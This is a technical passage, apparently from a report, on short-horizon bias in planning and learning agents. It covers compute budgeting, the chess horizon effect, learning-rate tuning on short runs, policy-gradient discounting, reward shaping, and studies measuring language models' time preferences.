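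Suppose half of an agent's decisions are close calls, where a search is worth 0.4, and half are clear cases, where it is worth nothing. Each search uses computation worth 0.1. A program that never searches gains nothing, and one that always searches gains 0.1 per decision on average. A third program checks which kind of decision it faces and searches only for the close calls. If the check uses computation worth 0.08, this program gains 0.07 on average, so always searching is better, although half of the searches are wasted. If the check uses computation worth only 0.02, the third program gains 0.13 and is the best of the three.

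A bounded-optimal program is hard to find because there are far too many possible programs to test, and the best one depends on how often the agent will meet each kind of decision, which the designer may not know. Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, under which a program is good enough if it would match the best program on the original machine when given a machine that is faster by some constant factor. This lets a designer ignore small inefficiencies, but the constant factor can be large.

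Under this definition, the designer should score every program with the evaluation discount factor and account for the rewards lost while it is computing. If a shallow search scores highest, the agent is using its machine well, even if it looks impatient.

### Budgets for language-model agents

The same problem arises for agents built on language models, because each additional line of reasoning, tool call or attempt at a task uses more resources. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that such an agent must constantly decide how much computation, money and human attention to use, and how much risk to take, in deciding what to do. Foster bases this on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that real decision-makers look for an option that is good enough given their limited time and information. The paper is conceptual and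 doesn't measure how well any method of budgeting works.

Foster distinguishes a resource limit from a budget. A limit stops a program once it has used a fixed amount, whatever the program is trying to do. An agent can reason about a budget and spend more when more is at stake. For example, an agent that monitors a company's servers might consider a $30 diagnosis with a 10% chance of preventing $1,000 of losses. The diagnosis would prevent $100 of losses on average, but a fixed limit of $20 per fault would rule it out. The same limit would allow the agent to spend $19 on a fault that costs the company $5.

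Budgeting also matters when an agent divides its effort between tasks. Suppose it must decide in advance how to split ten attempts between an easier task, with a 0.5 chance of success per attempt, and a harder one, with a 0.1 chance. Attempts are independent, and the agent can recognise a success. If a task has success probability p per attempt and has already been assigned n attempts, assigning it one more adds p(1−p)^n to the expected number of completed tasks. If the agent assigns each attempt where it adds the most, the easier task gets four and the harder one gets six, and the agent completes 1.41 tasks on average. With five attempts on each, it would complete 1.38.

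If each extra attempt at a task adds less than the one before, an agent can decide after each attempt whether to make another. This method fails for a long proof or a software project in which the first hours of work produce nothing usable. An agent that stops when its latest effort brings no visible improvement will drop such tasks early, even if finishing them is worth all the computation required. For these tasks, it should weigh the value of the finished result and the chance of success against the computation still needed, and revise that assessment at intermediate milestones.

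Foster also notes that stopping an agent after it has overspent can be too late, because the money is already spent and some actions can't be undone. He recommends predicting costs and intervening before the budget runs out. As the budget gets low, the agent should simplify its approach or ask for more, instead of failing abruptly. Ending a long-running agent can also destroy knowledge it has built up, so the downside of stopping it includes the work needed to recover that knowledge.

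An agent that decides for itself how much computation to use may overestimate the value of further thought and keep going. The designer should therefore set a hard cap that the agent can't raise, well above what ordinary tasks need. The designer should also record how much each extra round of reasoning changes the agent's decisions and their results. If the second half of the budget almost never changes a decision on routine tasks, the designer can move that computation to tasks with delayed consequences, where a longer search or a better estimate of the future is more likely to help.

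## Recognising and correcting short-horizon bias

A preference for early rewards is short-horizon bias only if it systematically departs from the agent's own stated objective. In the earlier choice between 10 units now (option A) and 1 unit per step from step 11 onwards (option B), taking A indicates this bias at an evaluation discount factor of 0.99 but is the right choice at 0.9. Taking A also doesn't indicate bias if the agent correctly expects a high risk of losing B, or if it looks impatient only because its forecasts are noisy.

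A single wrong choice doesn't establish a bias, because an agent can also err by waiting too long. Suppose a test has 100 choices in which waiting is right and 100 in which it is wrong. An agent that wrongly takes the early reward 30 times and wrongly waits 10 times favours early rewards. If waiting were right in all 200 choices, even an agent that chose at random would look short-sighted.

### Losses pushed out of view

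A win in chess counts the same on move 20 as on move 60, so the objective does not favour earlier wins. Yet a program that searches to a fixed depth can act as if a loss no longer matters once it has postponed the loss beyond that depth. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called this the horizon effect and traced it to the interaction between the program's estimate of a position and its rule for stopping the search.

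ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis in which White's bishop cannot escape Black's pawns. Any human player can see that the bishop is lost, but early programs could miss it because they looked only about three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn).

Suppose the bishop is worth three pawns and Black can capture it next turn. If White makes a quiet move, the capture comes at the second half-move and the program counts a loss of 3. If White instead offers a pawn that Black has to take, the capture of the bishop is delayed to the fourth half-move, beyond the search. The program counts a loss of only 1, so it gives up the pawn. On its next turn it faces the same choice and gives up another. When it runs out of such moves, it loses the bishop anyway and is down 5 instead of 3.

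Searching somewhat deeper may not help. A program that looks five half-moves ahead finds that one sacrifice doesn't save the bishop, but two sacrifices still delay the capture past the end of its search. In 1992 the computer scientist Tony Marsland, quoted on the Chessprogramming Wiki, listed these delaying moves as an unresolved defect of chess programs.

The usual remedy is to continue the search until the position is quiet, for instance until neither side has a capture worth making. This works in the example because the pending capture of the bishop keeps the search going. It can fail when the threat consists of quiet moves, such as moves that slowly surround a piece. A business agent with a 12-month plan may similarly pay a fee every year to move a debt into month 13.

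### Tuning on short runs

A neural network learns through many small updates, and the learning rate sets their size. Designers can let another program tune the learning rate, but each adjustment requires a training run, so they usually tune on runs far shorter than the real one. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, found that tuning on short runs produces learning rates that are much too small for long training.

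They explain the effect with a toy problem in which the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, is shaped like a bowl that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Measurements of its slope are noisy. Two directions are enough to show the conflict. In the steep direction, each update changes the error e to (1−α)e + αz, where α is the learning rate and z is noise with variance 1. The shallow direction has no noise, and each update changes e to (1−α/1000)e. At the start, the steep direction contributes 0.5 to the expected loss and the shallow one 5.

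| Updates | Loss with α = 0.1 | Loss with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.07 | 5.40 |
| 100 | 4.93 | 4.59 |
| 1,000 | 4.12 | 1.18 |

The small rate gives a lower loss in any trial shorter than about 55 updates, because it averages out the noise in the steep direction. But it makes almost no progress in the shallow direction. A better schedule uses the large rate for 990 updates and the small rate for the last ten, which reduces the loss to 0.77.

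Wu and colleagues' own version had 1,000 directions and 250 updates. A schedule that minimised the loss one step ahead finished with a loss of 63.86, worse than the 42.19 reached with the best constant settings. A schedule tuned for the final loss reached 4.25. It kept the learning rate high for about 50 updates, while the loss in the steep directions hardly fell, and then reduced it.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. They tuned schedules over runs of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps, then used each schedule to train for 20,000 steps. The schedule tuned on 100-step runs produced a final training loss over a thousand times higher than the one tuned on 20,000-step runs. The networks differed less in how many digits they misread, but the one trained with the 100-step schedule was still badly undertrained.

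The bias occurs only with both noise and unequal curvature. Without noise, or with the same curvature and noise in every direction, choosing the best learning rate one step at a time is optimal in the toy problem. But ignoring the noise during tuning can make training unstable. When Wu and colleagues tested candidate rates on a single repeated batch of data, the tuner picked rates that were too large for stable training.

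Short runs are also harmless if the real task is short, as when a system has to learn from a handful of examples, because the tuner's objective then matches the designer's. When the two differ, better tuning can produce worse results. In some early trials, a poor tuner got stuck at learning rates that happened to work well, and a more thorough one would have moved on to worse values.

### Information that pays off later

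An agent can also undervalue information, because a test reduces reward immediately and its benefit comes only later, through better choices. In the comparison described earlier from *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026), the agent with a bonus for information lost its advantage over the reward-only planner when γ fell from 0.99 to 0.9.

In the bandit task, one of four options gives a reward of 10 units and each of the others gives 1. An inspection subtracts 0.5 units and is correct 80% of the time. The reward totals below are undiscounted, so a planner that discounts rewards optimises a different objective from the one they measure.

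| γ used in planning | Agent | Inspections | Success | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Reward only | 2.1 | 64.0% | 5.70 |
| 0.9 | Information-seeking | 2.1 | 59.2% | 5.30 |
| 0.99 | Reward only | 2.4 | 63.6% | 5.53 |
| 0.99 | Information-seeking | 5.0 | 85.6% | 6.23 |

The low planning factor limited the information-seeking agent, and raising it added almost a full unit of reward. Raising it did not help the reward-only agent, which earned only 5.56 even without discounting. It searched only two steps ahead on this task, too few to count the benefit of five inspections. A planner that searched far enough would not need a bonus for gathering information, because its estimate of later rewards would already include the benefit.

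Success rates can overstate the value of the information. On the diagnosis task at γ = 0.99, the information-seeking agent's success rate was 7 points higher than the other agent's, but it ran about four more tests per episode, each of which reduced its reward by 1 unit. These penalties offset most of the gain, so its total reward was only slightly higher (−1.56 against −1.65).

Too much credit for information also does harm. When Cooper and Velasquez gave information 100 times the weight on the bandit task, the agent made 12.4 inspections and succeeded 99.8% of the time, but earned only 3.78 units. A designer should score an agent by its full objective rather than by how thoroughly it investigates.

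### When looking further makes things worse

Looking further ahead doesn't always improve a decision, even when the agent knows the rules perfectly. Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that in some game trees, searching deeper makes a program more likely to choose badly, an effect he called pathology.

Suppose every position has two possible moves and is either won or lost for the player about to move. A won position has exactly one winning move, and a lost position has none. The program's estimate of each position has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

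If the program searches one half-move ahead, it misjudges a lost position when it misjudges either of the two positions that follow, a chance of 1 − 0.9², or 19%. It misjudges a won position only when it overlooks the winning move and judges the losing move correctly, a chance of 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. Its average error rate over the two kinds of position rises from 10% to 14%. Repeating the calculation gives 17% for two half-moves, 23% for three and 27% for four.

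Real chess programs usually do benefit from deeper search, because neighbouring positions tend to have related values, so errors are not independent, and because some lines end early in a definite result. But the example shows why a designer should test whether extra depth helps, especially if the estimates at the edge of the search are unreliable.

Looking further can also reveal a gain before it reveals the cost. In an example from Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, an agent can take 10 units now or a stream that pays 0, then 50, then −50. The stream is worth

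50γ − 50γ²

which is more than 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. If the true objective has no discounting, the stream is worth nothing and the agent should take the 10. A planner with γ = 0.2 does so, and so does one with γ = 0.9. A planner with γ = 0.5 takes the stream and loses 10 units.

The same thing happens with a fixed look-ahead. An undiscounted planner that counts only the first payment takes the 10, one that counts two takes the stream, and one that counts all three takes the 10 again. A designer who tries only a very short and a very long horizon would miss the harmful horizons in between.

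### A training shortcut that changes the objective

Some agents never search at all and instead learn a policy through training. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in whichever direction raises the expected total reward. For a discounted objective, the correct update is the average of

Σ γ^t × ψ_t × Q_t

where ψ_t is the change in the parameters that makes the action at step t more likely, and Q_t is the discounted value of everything that follows that action. Many programs drop the γ^t and keep the discounting inside Q_t. Late decisions then influence training as much as early ones, although the stated objective gives them less weight.

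*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves that the shortcut may not follow the slope of any objective. Its example has two consecutive decisions, each with its own parameter. If the updates followed the slope of an objective, changing the first parameter would affect the slope for the second exactly as much as changing the second affects the slope for the first. With the shortcut, one of these effects is γ times the other, so they match only when γ = 1.

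In another of their examples, the agent ends up with the worst possible policy. The agent uses the same probability of choosing action 1 at every step. At the first step, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives −1. At the second step, action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives 2, but action 1 leads to a final reward of 100 and action 2 to a final reward of −100. The total reward is 99 for always choosing action 1 and −99 for always choosing action 2.

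With γ = 0, the stated objective counts only the first reward, so action 1 is best. The correct update gives the second step zero weight and so favours action 1. The shortcut gives the second step full weight. Action 1 earns 2 units more immediate reward at the first step, but action 2 earns 4 units more at the second, so training pushes the agent towards action 2, which is worst both with and without discounting. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for γ of 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough.

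"Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?" (Nota and Thomas, 2020) reviewed eight algorithms in a popular software library. All eight omitted the discount factor γ^t, and only one of the accompanying papers mentioned this. The proof in "Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?" covers the plain update but not every complete algorithm, since many also reuse old data or add other terms. The paper also acknowledges that programs that omit γ^t work well in practice, for reasons that remain unclear.

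Zhang, Laroche and colleagues offer a partial explanation in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022). They trained two kinds of simulated robot with six discount factors each, for a total of 12 tasks. The shortcut beat the correct update in 8 of the 12, even when they scored the agents by discounted reward. In all 8, the correct update did better when late steps helped train the network's shared layers without directly changing the policy. The late steps apparently helped the network learn useful features of the world.

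They then reversed the sign of every reward after the point where γ^t falls below 5%, which is step 299 at γ = 0.99. The agent now learned behaviour from late steps that was wrong for the early steps that mattered, and the shortcut lost by a large margin in 10 of the 12 tasks. The shortcut is therefore a reasonable risk when late situations resemble early ones, but not when they call for different behaviour.

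If the true objective is undiscounted, the discounting that remains in Q_t causes short-sightedness. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) shows that the resulting error in the update has an upper bound proportional to 1−γ. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts that bound tenfold.

### Language-model agents on long tasks

A language-model agent can fail a long task without being short-sighted. It may choose the right plan every time and still fail because small errors accumulate, as in the half-life model.

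In 2025, Akshit Sinha and colleagues isolated this kind of failure in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list that matched words to numbers, and at each turn the model had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. The models already had the knowledge and the plan, so the experiment tested only execution. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on. Models, including larger ones, also made more mistakes when the record of earlier turns contained more errors. Letting a model reason before answering greatly reduced this effect.

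*Vending-Bench*, by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, also from 2025, is closer to a real business. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tested, finished with about $2,218 on average over five runs, but its worst run lost money, ending at $476. Agents forgot orders or assumed that deliveries had arrived before they had, and some then drifted into irrelevant activity. These failures had no clear link to when the model's context window filled up.

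METR's measurements show that newer models can complete much longer tasks. Like the generated tasks in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, they measure how reliably an agent executes a task, not how much weight it gives to later rewards. A low final balance in a business simulation is therefore still hard to interpret, because it could come from unreliable execution or from giving later rewards too little weight.

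To distinguish short-horizon bias from poor execution, a designer can let ordinary code carry out the daily work and leave the model a single decision. For example, the model could keep $200 or spend it today on a better machine that is certain to add $2 a day for a year, or $730 in total. If the model buys the machine in this test but never does so in the full simulation, poor execution is the more likely explanation. If it keeps the cash even in this test, the designer should examine its objective, beliefs and calculation.

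### Finding the cause

If an agent with an evaluation discount factor of 0.99 chooses A over B, the designer can change one thing at a time and see whether the agent still chooses A.

The designer changes only when B's payments start, keeping the payments themselves and their certainty the same, and finds the immediate amount that the agent would accept instead. The table gives this amount for an agent that follows its objective and for two that don't.

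| B starts at step | Correct value, γ = 0.99 | Effective γ of 0.9 | γ = 0.99, search stops after step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 89.5 | 3.1 | 16.3 |
| 21 | 81.0 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| 31 | 73.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

A drop by the same percentage with each extra step of delay suggests a discount factor or a constant hazard, while a sudden drop to zero suggests that the search stops at a fixed depth. This test can't distinguish an agent that cares less about later rewards from one that expects a 10% chance of losing them at each step, because both can produce the 0.9 column.

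**A designer can test for short-horizon bias by raising only the computing budget.** An agent with a correct model and no estimate of the value beyond its search should switch to B once it looks 22 steps ahead. If it does, its calculation was stopping too soon. If it doesn't, the designer should check that the extra computation goes into looking further. A planner can instead draw more samples of the same ten steps, and a learning-rate tuner can pursue a short-run target more thoroughly. Trying several budgets is best because the agent's choice may change more than once, as it does with the stream of 0, 50 and −50.

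To find out why the agent rejects B, the designer can give it the true probability of receiving each payment. If the agent then takes B, its beliefs about B were too pessimistic. The designer shouldn't also supply B's total value, since that would do the agent's calculation for it. If the agent switches to B only after being told that B is worth 89.5, the problem was computation. The agent must believe the probabilities it is given, which the designer can check by asking it to predict some payments.

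In one test, the designer changes only the stated objective, from γ = 0.9 in one trial to γ = 0.99 in another. An agent that follows its instructions takes A in the first and B in the second, since the preferred option changes at about γ = 0.946. If the agent takes B at 0.99 as soon as the designer makes the objective explicit, it was probably using different values before. If it takes A both times, it may be ignoring the stated objective, perhaps because its training or its planning factor has built in another one. If the agent uses a learned policy that does no planning, the test is informative only if the designer retrains the agent.

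When short-horizon bias has two causes, correcting only one may not change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent wrongly expects a 10% hazard per step and also looks only 15 steps ahead. Correcting the forecast alone makes B look worth 4.4 units, and extending the search alone makes it look worth 2.6, so the agent still takes A in both trials. With both corrections, B is worth 89.5. The designer should test the changes in combination before ruling out any cause.

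The trials also need a case in which waiting is wrong. If B made only five payments, starting at step 11, it would be worth 4.4 units and the agent should take A. Without this case, an agent that always picks the later option would pass every trial. With language models, the designer should repeat each trial many times and vary the wording, because the same model can answer differently between runs.

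### Matching the remedy to the cause

If the agent's objective discounts future rewards too heavily, the designer has to change the objective. If the agent is too pessimistic, it needs better evidence. The remaining remedies are for agents that have the right objective but search or train over too short a horizon.

When a planner's search stops early, the correction that needs the least computation is often a better estimate of the value beyond the stopping point, though training on short episodes can give that estimate the same bias. The horizon effect also means that an estimate may be accurate in settled situations but badly wrong when a loss is pending, so the designer should test it separately on cases with a pending loss.

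Reward shaping gives an agent extra rewards on the way to a distant goal. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Over the whole future, the discounted extra rewards cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. Every policy from that state gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

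In the A/B choice with γ = 0.99, let Φ be zero before the choice and after choosing A, and equal to B's remaining value after choosing B. Choosing B then brings an immediate extra reward of 89.5. The extra reward is zero while the agent waits and −1 at each payment, which cancels the payment. B's total value is still 89.5, but a planner that looks only one step ahead can now find it.

The guarantee applies to the full sum of rewards, not to a search that stops early. For a planner with a short look-ahead, shaping is equivalent to using Φ as the value estimate for the last state it examines, so a bad Φ leads to bad choices. If the designer mistakenly sets Φ to 50 on the path to a worthless option, the planner takes that option because the later deductions fall beyond its look-ahead. Informal bonuses are riskier still, because an agent that earns 1 unit for every step towards a goal and loses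 nothing for stepping away can earn more by walking back and forth than by reaching the goal.

Another approach is to learn values for several horizons at once, as Fedus and colleagues did in their 2019 work on hyperbolic weights, mentioned earlier. A suitable average of value functions with different discount factors can reproduce a hyperbolic weight, and they found that learning many horizons together was often enough to improve a strong game-playing agent. But they fixed the averaging weights in advance, so the agent couldn't move to a longer horizon when a new task required one.

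Samiei and colleagues trained an agent that kept separate value estimates for ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1, with a small network that learned how to weight them in each state. Learning the weights makes sense because the best discount factor varied with the task. On a grid where the agent had to collect scattered rewards, effective horizons of 16 and 32 steps worked best. When it had to find a large reward before it disappeared and then collect smaller ones, a horizon of 128 steps worked best.

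The agent trained on three tasks in turn, for 4,000 episodes each, and its total reward stayed between 36 and the maximum of 40. In the last task, it always learned to collect the large reward, worth 36, but was less reliable at collecting the small ones. In five runs on that task, it gave most weight to discount factors that performed poorly when used alone. The designers also reset its exploration at each change of task and chose a learning rate for each task by hand, so the agent didn't adapt entirely by itself.

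Learning every horizon in one network can remove the advantage of using a shorter one. Zhang and colleagues trained agents to maximise undiscounted reward over episodes of up to 1,000 steps, using value estimates that covered between 16 and 1,024 future steps. An intermediate length usually worked best, but the shorter lengths lost their advantage when the network had to learn all 1,024 together. The researchers infer that different horizons need different features, which one network may not be able to represent well at the same time.

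When short training episodes cause the bias, lengthening them is the most direct remedy. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, learning-rate schedules tuned over 20,000 steps avoided the damage caused by tuning over 100 steps. But each longer run takes 200 times as many steps, and every adjustment of the learning rate requires a new run. Longer episodes can also make learning noisier, because each episode's total reward depends on more chance events. In six simulated robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues always got the best results with some discounting in the value estimates, even though they scored the agents on undiscounted reward. A designer can lengthen episodes in stages, keeping the score undiscounted throughout, and stop when longer episodes no longer improve decisions with delayed consequences.

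## Measuring how a language model trades sooner against later

Unlike a conventional planner, a language model has no discount factor that its designer can look up. Any patience it shows comes from its training, so researchers have to infer how it discounts from the choices it makes, mostly using methods borrowed from experiments on people. The estimates so far depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions.

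### From choices to a curve

In the standard method, a researcher repeatedly offers the model a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and tells it to answer only A or B. The researcher varies the later sum to find the indifference point, where the model picks each option half the time. The sooner sum divided by the later sum at that point is the weight the model gives to money at that delay. The researcher repeats this at several delays and fits a curve to the weights.

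In this invented example, a model chooses between $1,000 now and a larger sum in 12 months, and sees each pair 20 times, half of them in reverse order. It chooses the later sum once at $1,200, 5 times at $1,400, 10 times at $1,600, 15 times at $1,800 and 19 times at $2,000. A logistic curve (an S-shaped curve for probabilities) fitted to these choices crosses one half at $1,600, so the weight at 12 months is 1,000/1,600 = 0.625. The table adds three delays and the two usual discount curves, where n is the delay in months.

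| Delay in months | Indifference point (invented) | Weight | Hyperbola, 1/(1 + 0.05n) | Exponential, 0.9686^n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $1,300 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.826 |
| 12 | $1,600 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.682 |
| 24 | $2,150 | 0.465 | 0.455 | 0.465 |
| 60 | $4,100 | 0.244 | 0.250 | 0.148 |

The hyperbola's average error is 0.004, compared with 0.052 for the best exponential. The questions covered delays of up to five years, and the choice of curve matters even more beyond that range. For a payment 20 years away, the hyperbola gives a weight of 7.7% and the exponential gives 0.05%.

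Hyperbolic discounting can still reduce the weight of later payments sharply. This model's curve gives a payment five years away about a quarter of its full weight, whereas a constant discount factor of 0.99 per month would give it 55%.

With an open model, a researcher can avoid repeated sampling by reading the scores, called logits, that the model assigns to the possible answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that the rule for turning these scores into probabilities is one economists already use to describe human choice. At a temperature of 1 (temperature is the setting that controls how random the answers are), the model picks answer A about three times as often as answer B if A's score is 1.1 higher. Buchanan and Foster measured attitudes to risk, but the same method works for choices about time.

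### Which models give a regular curve

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. A hyperbola fitted the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, and an exponential fitted them poorly. The hyperbola fitted better for models that scored higher on a general knowledge test, but this trend covers only models whose answers gave a consistent curve, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded the rest. They also conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. A good hyperbolic fit isn't enough to show this, because the weight depends on how steep the hyperbola is.

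Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found much less regularity in smaller open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. They offered sums of up to $85 at delays of up to 180 days, in both orders, and told the model to weigh the payoff of waiting against the time. They then fitted the probability of waiting as a logistic function of

b₀ + b_d × delay + b_p × premium

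where the premium is the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the sooner one. A longer delay should require a larger premium. For Qwen3-4B, the fit implied the reverse, and most of the other models also lacked the expected pattern. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, with or without a reasoning phase before its answer, though reasoning changed how large a premium it required.

The questions may explain part of this disorder. At an interest rate of 5% a year, an investor would want a premium of about 2.4% to wait 180 days, and nearly all the premiums offered were larger. A model that chose like an investor would therefore wait almost every time, and its few other choices would make for a poor estimate of the effect of delay.

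Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, measured two Qwen models in two ways and got opposite results. First they used a standard 27-question test designed for people, which estimates k in the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt), with t in days. Then, for each question, they varied the later sum, to at most 20 times the immediate sum, until the model's answer changed.

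| Measurement | k per day | Value now of $100 in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| People in a control group, questionnaire | 0.013 | $43 |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | 0.0025 | $80 |
| Qwen3-4B, median from flipped answers | 0.018 | $36 |
| Qwen3-8B, questionnaire | 0.0016 | $86 |
| Qwen3-8B, median from flipped answers | 0.057 | $15 |

On the questionnaire, the models look five to eight times as patient as people. The second method makes them look less patient than people, although the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. The second method found a flip on 26 of the 27 questions for Qwen3-4B but on only 8 for Qwen3-8B, so the larger model's median leaves out 19 questions. The paper's main claim, that language models discount less steeply than people, is based on the questionnaire.

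Even the discount rates from the questionnaire are low only by human standards. At k = 0.0016, a payment a year away loses 37% of its value, far more than any ordinary interest rate would justify.

The two papers also seem to disagree about Qwen3-4B, which has a sensible k in one and a reversed response to delay in the other. Their different analyses probably explain much of this. The questionnaire's scoring assumes hyperbolic discounting and picks the k that matches the most answers, so it always returns a number. Tak and colleagues' fit lets the effect of delay have either sign, so it can show that the usual curve doesn't apply. They also had the model reason before answering, whereas in the questionnaire it had to reply directly.

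### How the question changes the answer

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested whether instructions could make 12 models more or less patient. They showed each model a numbered list of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked for the number of the first one where it would take the later payment. They compared the discount factors implied by the answers when the prompt told the model to be future-oriented and when it said to be present-oriented. The largest possible difference was 0.33, from 0.62 to 0.95.

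Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came near this maximum. They also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. Telling models that they lived in Iran, the USA or Europe made no consistent difference. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while GPT-4o gave scattered answers and became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

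That last result is surprising given GPT-4o's smooth curve in *Utility Engineering*. The difference in prompts is a likely reason. *Utility Engineering* presented one choice at a time, whereas Mazyaki and colleagues asked for a position in a list, where a patient model should give a low number. GPT-4o may have given a higher number to express more concern for the future. Asking the eight questions separately would test this explanation.

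The list also can't measure ordinary patience. If its highest value, 0.95, comes from the choice between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks, it means that a payment loses almost half its value for each year of delay. A model that discounts money at 5% a year would then get the same score as one that discounts it at nearly 50%.

The order of the options can make a model appear to have a preference it doesn't have. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later sum 100% of the time when it came second and 23% when it came first. Its overall rate of 62% could be mistaken for a mild preference for waiting. Order affected Claude Opus 4.7 much less, with rates of 96% when the later sum came second and 92% when it came first.

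Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, stops this bias from favouring either option but can make the bias look like indifference. Buchanan and Foster found that the position of an option, or an extra option that nobody should choose, could change how strongly a model favoured one investment over another. This rarely changed which investment the model chose unless it ranked the two nearly equally. Time preference measurements are especially exposed to this problem because researchers look for an indifference point, where the options are nearly equal.

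The language of the prompt can also affect how patient a model is. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), an early GPT model was more patient when asked in languages that don't require speakers to mark the future grammatically. The 95% intervals for its discount rate were 1.715 to 1.948 in those languages and 1.948 to 2.210 in the others. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's preferences agreed closely across seven languages, but they compared its ratings of many kinds of outcome, not its discount curves, and such ratings can correlate strongly even if the model's patience differs between languages.

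Asking a model to reason first doesn't guarantee a more sensible answer. When required to explain its choice, Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $620 in a week and gave inflation as a reason not to wait. In another trial it argued for taking $14 today, but its final answer was to wait for $280. Qwen3-8B, when told to act as a person addicted to heroin, chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately, saying that waiting might help with impulse control. In the original study, people with heroin addiction were less patient than the control group, so the model seems to have drawn on advice about recovery rather than on how such people behave.

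### What the answers are about

All these studies used money, so their fitted curves don't measure pure time preference. In the invented example, the model required $4,100 after five years, although $1,000 invested at 5% would have grown to only $1,276. Interest alone can't explain that gap, but the answer might also reflect an expected need for the money sooner or the risk that the later payment wouldn't arrive.

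Prompts that describe a person's circumstances make it harder to tell whether a model's choice reflects a change in how much weight it gives later welfare. Tannira and Bettencourt show that poor people's greater impatience can be a rational response to the rewards and risks they face. Likewise, a model told to imagine a disaster may choose the early payment because that is the sound choice for someone short of food or cash, even though the weight it gives later welfare hasn't changed.

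A model may also respond to the question as if it were a test. In one of Tak and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-4B was offered a choice between receiving $20 and receiving $30. It wrote that it couldn't receive money, raised the question of what the user expected, and settled on "Indifferent" as correct, but then answered $30. Answers like this may reflect the model's prediction of what people would choose, or of what the examiner wants. A human-like hyperbola could therefore come from human examples in the training text. The researcher can ask separately what a typical person would choose, what an adviser should recommend, and what the model would do with a client's money. If the three curves are the same, the model may be repeating one norm in every role.

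The shape of the curve doesn't show what caused it either. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) quotes the psychologist George Ainslie's observation that most adults would rather have $50 now than $100 in two years, but almost none would rather have $50 in four years than $100 in six. A special preference for the present could explain these choices, but an agent would also make them if it averaged the weights from two constant yearly discount factors, 0.4 and 0.9, much like the earlier agent that was unsure of its hazard rate. Noisy forecasts can also produce a hyperbolic discount curve.

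Ainslie's pair is still a useful test for a language model. If the model reverses its choice, the researcher can tell it that four years have passed as expected and ask again. Only the answer to this follow-up shows whether the model would abandon its plan.

### From stated choices to conduct

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could follow a stated time horizon. They added a deadline to the same choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the larger sum about half the time, because it almost always picked whichever option was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 always chose correctly, and GPT-5.4 did so at least 97% of the time.

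The researchers attribute Claude's success to a crude rule of taking the earlier payment whenever the deadline is under ten years. But if the later payment arrives in year ten, that rule gives the right answer at all three deadlines. Moving the later payment to year four would show whether Claude's switching point moves with it. Even then, the test would measure how well a model follows an instruction about time, rather than how patient it is without such an instruction.

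A model's stated preferences may also fail to predict what it does when it isn't choosing between two given options. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and compared the answers with preferences measured earlier. The largest models named their highest-rated option just over 60% of the time. This is far better than chance if there are many options, but it leaves many exceptions. Naming a painting is also much closer to answering a questionnaire than to running a business for a year. None of the discounting results above come from a long task, where a model must notice an investment opportunity for itself and keep to its plan.

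### Changing the preference from inside

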